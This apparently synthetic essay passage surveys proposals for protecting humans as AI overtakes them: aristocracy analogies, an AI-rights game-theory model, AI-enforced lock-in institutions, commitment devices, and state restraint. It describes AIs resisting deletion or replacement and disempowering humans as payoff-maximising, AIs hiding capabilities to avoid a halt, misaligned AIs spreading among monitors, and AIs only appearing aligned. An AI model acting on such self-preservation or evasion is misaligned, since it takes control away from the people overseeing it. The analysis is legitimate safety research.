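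Barnett replies to the gradual disempowerment argument that groups often lose relative power without becoming worse off. The Industrial Revolution reduced aristocrats' influence, but economic growth let others gain without making individual aristocrats poorer. He adds that people outside the aristocracy mattered too, as AIs might. This last point concerns whether the change would be good overall and gives no reason to think humans would be protected.

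David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, drew the opposite lesson from the same case in an interview recorded in August 2025 and posted by Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth, and he believed they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He accepted that humans might keep receiving a small income indefinitely, but thought they would be very vulnerable.

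The evidence on wealth mostly supports Barnett. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, individual landowners lost little materially from the Industrial Revolution, and a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) used the official valuations of hereditary peers' estates at death. Peers' average wealth did not fall even during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century. It declined seriously only from the Second World War. It began to recover in the 1980s and reached Victorian levels again in real terms, though not relative to other people's wealth.

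Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, instead date the start of the decline to the end of the First World War. The dates may differ because newly created peers from business were much richer than the old landed peers, and their wealth masked the landed peers' losses between the wars. Some of the later decline may also reflect wealth that families hid. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* cites an estimate that hidden wealth explains 20 to 32 per cent of the fall among the richest Britons up to 1992.

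Aristocrats kept their wealth for generations after industry overtook land. Their eventual losses had more to do with post-war politics and taxation than with any failing of their own. In 1911, Parliament had taken away the House of Lords' power to block tax laws, so the peers could not stop others from setting the tax rules.

They also had advantages that humans might lack. Growing cities needed food from their land, so they still owned something the rising class wanted. They could invest in industry, marry into business families or take paid work, and successful businessmen became peers themselves. To merge with AI in this way, humans would probably need the enhanced minds that Barnett hopes for, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

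## What could humans settle while they are still the stronger party?

Humans can still block rules they dislike, a power Britain's House of Lords lost in 1911. Several proposals would use that power to set terms with AI systems before the balance of power shifts. Each proposal needs someone to enforce those terms afterwards, when humans may no longer be able to.

### Rights to contract, own and sue

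*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It concerns systems of very roughly human ability that can plan strategically and whose goals conflict with human goals.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, and may delete the old one. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist. Because governments would probably side with the developer, it also has reason to disable them. Salib and Goldstein assume that either side's attack would aim to disempower the other for good, since a limited attack would invite retaliation. They give the outcomes these illustrative values:

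| What happens | Under present law | With contract rights and enough trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Threatening AIs with punishment would not change this, because they already expect deletion.

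A right not to be deleted might make obedience more attractive to AIs, but Salib and Goldstein show how fragile this solution is. Suppose humans can gain 5,000 by exploiting obedient AIs, and the right transfers part of that gain to the AIs. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would then attack. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions, but if the gain were only 3,999, no transfer could meet both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives AIs comes out of the humans' share.

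Contracts can leave both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the deal. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in, but they can enforce a series of small exchanges. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them each has gained more than the 5,000 an attack would bring.

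The other rights make contracts worth having. An AI that could not keep its pay would have no reason to work for it, and if humans could freely destroy AIs, any offer from humans would amount to a threat. Salib and Goldstein point to the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, whose arrest could wipe out the debts they owed. Fines could also deter AIs once they had property.

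The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but exchanges far in the future add almost no present value. If both sides discount the future at 10 per cent a year, 5,000 now is worth as much as 500 a year for ever. Trade must therefore bring each side more than 500 a year, or at least 167 exchanges a year, however long it lasts. Past gains do not count, so if an AI's trade with humans shrank below that level, it would gain more by attacking, even after decades of peace.

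Mutual attack remains a stable outcome even after AIs get rights, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when a side thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Rights might therefore work best if humans granted them early, while the two sides had time to build confidence in each other.

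Salib and Goldstein cite two studies as evidence that trade promotes peace. One found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. The other was an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither study shows what happens when one side stops needing the other.

Salib and Goldstein's scheme excludes AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They think this stage could be a long way off, because comparative advantage might keep human work worth buying. But they accept that the scheme would fail if human labour lost its value. AIs might still buy land or materials from humans, but only until they had what they wanted.

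Human courts could enforce the first contracts. After AIs became stronger, the courts would have power over them only if the AIs wanted the courts to continue. In this proposal, they would want that because of their trade with humans.

### Institutions that aligned AI would preserve

AI systems could also enforce a rule because they shared its aims. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this could make institutions far more stable than any in history. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think AGI could enable it to pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years. They claim this is feasible, but do not claim it is likely.

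Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors read the rules differently. In 1903 the US Supreme Court let Congress decide whether a treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche still applied. An AI-run institution could store a mind that understood a rule as the institution's founders did, and consult that mind when a new case arose. Error-correcting codes could keep the stored copy exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

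An AI's goals might still shift as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting it often from its original state, or putting hard questions to several copies with different experience and taking a majority vote. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Voting would not correct a fault that all five copies shared from training. At the extreme, the institution could forbid the AI from pursuing any line of thought that might change its values, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

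It would also have to prevent outsiders from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and stop them from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival.

The proposal could make alignment last, but only if somebody had achieved it first. If the founders handed power to AIs that only appeared to share their goals, the safeguards against change would preserve the mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that developers could probably solve alignment with enough time and effort, because they can test AIs in many simulated situations and may learn to read the AIs' reasoning. However, the tests are less reliable when models recognise them.

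The same methods would preserve bad rules as well as good ones. An institution could ensure that future decisions were democratic, or that everybody revered a particular religion. The UN Charter has kept Britain and France in permanent seats for eighty years with nothing stronger than an amendment rule. If the victors of 1815 had been able to build an institution like this, its rules might still bind people today while protecting only those its founders chose to protect, such as hereditary monarchs.

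A narrower lock would reduce this danger. Finnveden and colleagues allow for institutions that only certain people's decisions can change. A rule could in principle be amendable by humans but not by AIs. Humans could then correct their mistakes, but whoever held the right to amend the rule would have great power over everyone else.

### Commitments made before leverage runs out

Mohseni thinks human leverage can give people time to solve alignment but cannot substitute for alignment. He advises that, while humans can still stop AI development, they find ways to hold AI to later terms.

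An AI might also want a way to bind itself. Suppose the present arrangement gives humans 60 units of benefit and AI 40. A more capable AI would raise the total to 200, but it could then limit humans to 30. If humans foresee this, they will halt development, and the AI will stay at 40. If the AI could bind itself now to leave humans 80, development could continue and the AI would get 120.

Mohseni gives two reasons to act early. The device that holds an AI to an agreement has to work on an AI that may later be clever enough to get around it, and the agreement's terms will reflect each side's bargaining power when they make it. Nobody has yet built such a device. Humans can enforce the terms themselves while they can still halt development. After that, enforcement would depend on other AIs or on the AI's own values.

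To know how long they will remain the stronger party, humans would have to watch how much AI still depends on them, as well as how capable it is. Mohseni suggests tracking how much of AI's supply of labour, chips and power still requires people. Learning to run a chip factory without staff would reduce that dependence in a way that proving harder theorems would not. He also advises against basing a halt on capability alone, since that would encourage AIs to hide what they can do. Dependence may be harder to hide, since inspectors can see whether a factory still needs its workers.

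An AI's dependence on humans helps only the people it cannot bypass. Suppose a supply of chips is worth 20 to an AI, and either of two countries would sell it for anything above 2. If the countries compete, the price will fall towards 2, but together they could hold out for much more. Mohseni therefore treats control over computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety. Rivalry between governments could lose humanity most of its leverage long before AI stopped depending on it.

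He advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that misaligned AIs cannot spread among the monitors. This is hard because human monitors may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. In 2026, Anthropic relied on a Claude model for much of its search through the records of other Claude models. An AI from another developer would be more independent, but it might share some of the same faults if its training was similar.

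### A leading state that binds itself

Governments face a related problem with one another. A country about to acquire much more capable AI might frighten its rivals into attacking first. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could reassure its rivals. The rules they discuss would bind a government whose power comes from AI, rather than the AI itself.

Rivals might fear that AI would give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that this is possible, but a rival might still go to war to prevent it. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if it easily could.

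Such a promise is hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office before their country gained the advantage.

An expensive gesture proves little about a country's intentions if it costs the same whatever the country does later. Suppose the United States could spend 10 on a gesture to avoid a war that would cost it 50. A restrained government would do this, but so would an aggressive one that expected to gain 100 by crushing its rivals later. Public promises are somewhat more credible, because breaking them damages a country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough, since American voters might not object to a broken promise and other states might no longer be able to retaliate.

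They see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. To deter the aggressive government in the example, the chips would have to be worth more than 100 to it. That government might also try to seize the chips, but it would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

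The strongest way to reassure rivals would be to make such an attack impossible. AI systems could be designed to refuse to help with one, or weapons could be designed to fire only after an enemy had struck. Rivals would have to verify that the United States had no secret data centres or large stock of ordinary weapons, and that its next AI would refuse too. Each AI could be designed to pass the refusal on to its successor, but this could make AI harder to correct. Patell and Guest warn that it would mean suppressing developers' ability to change an AI's goals.

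Punishment could also be automatic. For example, a switch could cut power to military data centres after an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty may need states willing to carry it out.

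For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. The wording of these measures would matter. For example, a 2014 bill required consultation for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might not meet either condition.

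They judge that none of these measures would be enough alone, but that several together might be if rivals were already unsure what to expect. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States would get it at 60 per cent, and the chance that it would then attack at 50 per cent. The overall risk is 15 per cent. If a war to prevent the attack would do the rival a tenth as much harm as the attack itself, and would be sure to work, the rival will fight at any risk above 10 per cent. Measures that halved the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would attack would lower the overall risk to 7.5 per cent, and the rival would not fight. America's recent withdrawals from international bodies probably make such reassurance harder.

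Restraint by a stronger state might need to last only until its rivals caught up. Humans may never catch up with AI, so an agreement protecting them from it might have to last indefinitely.
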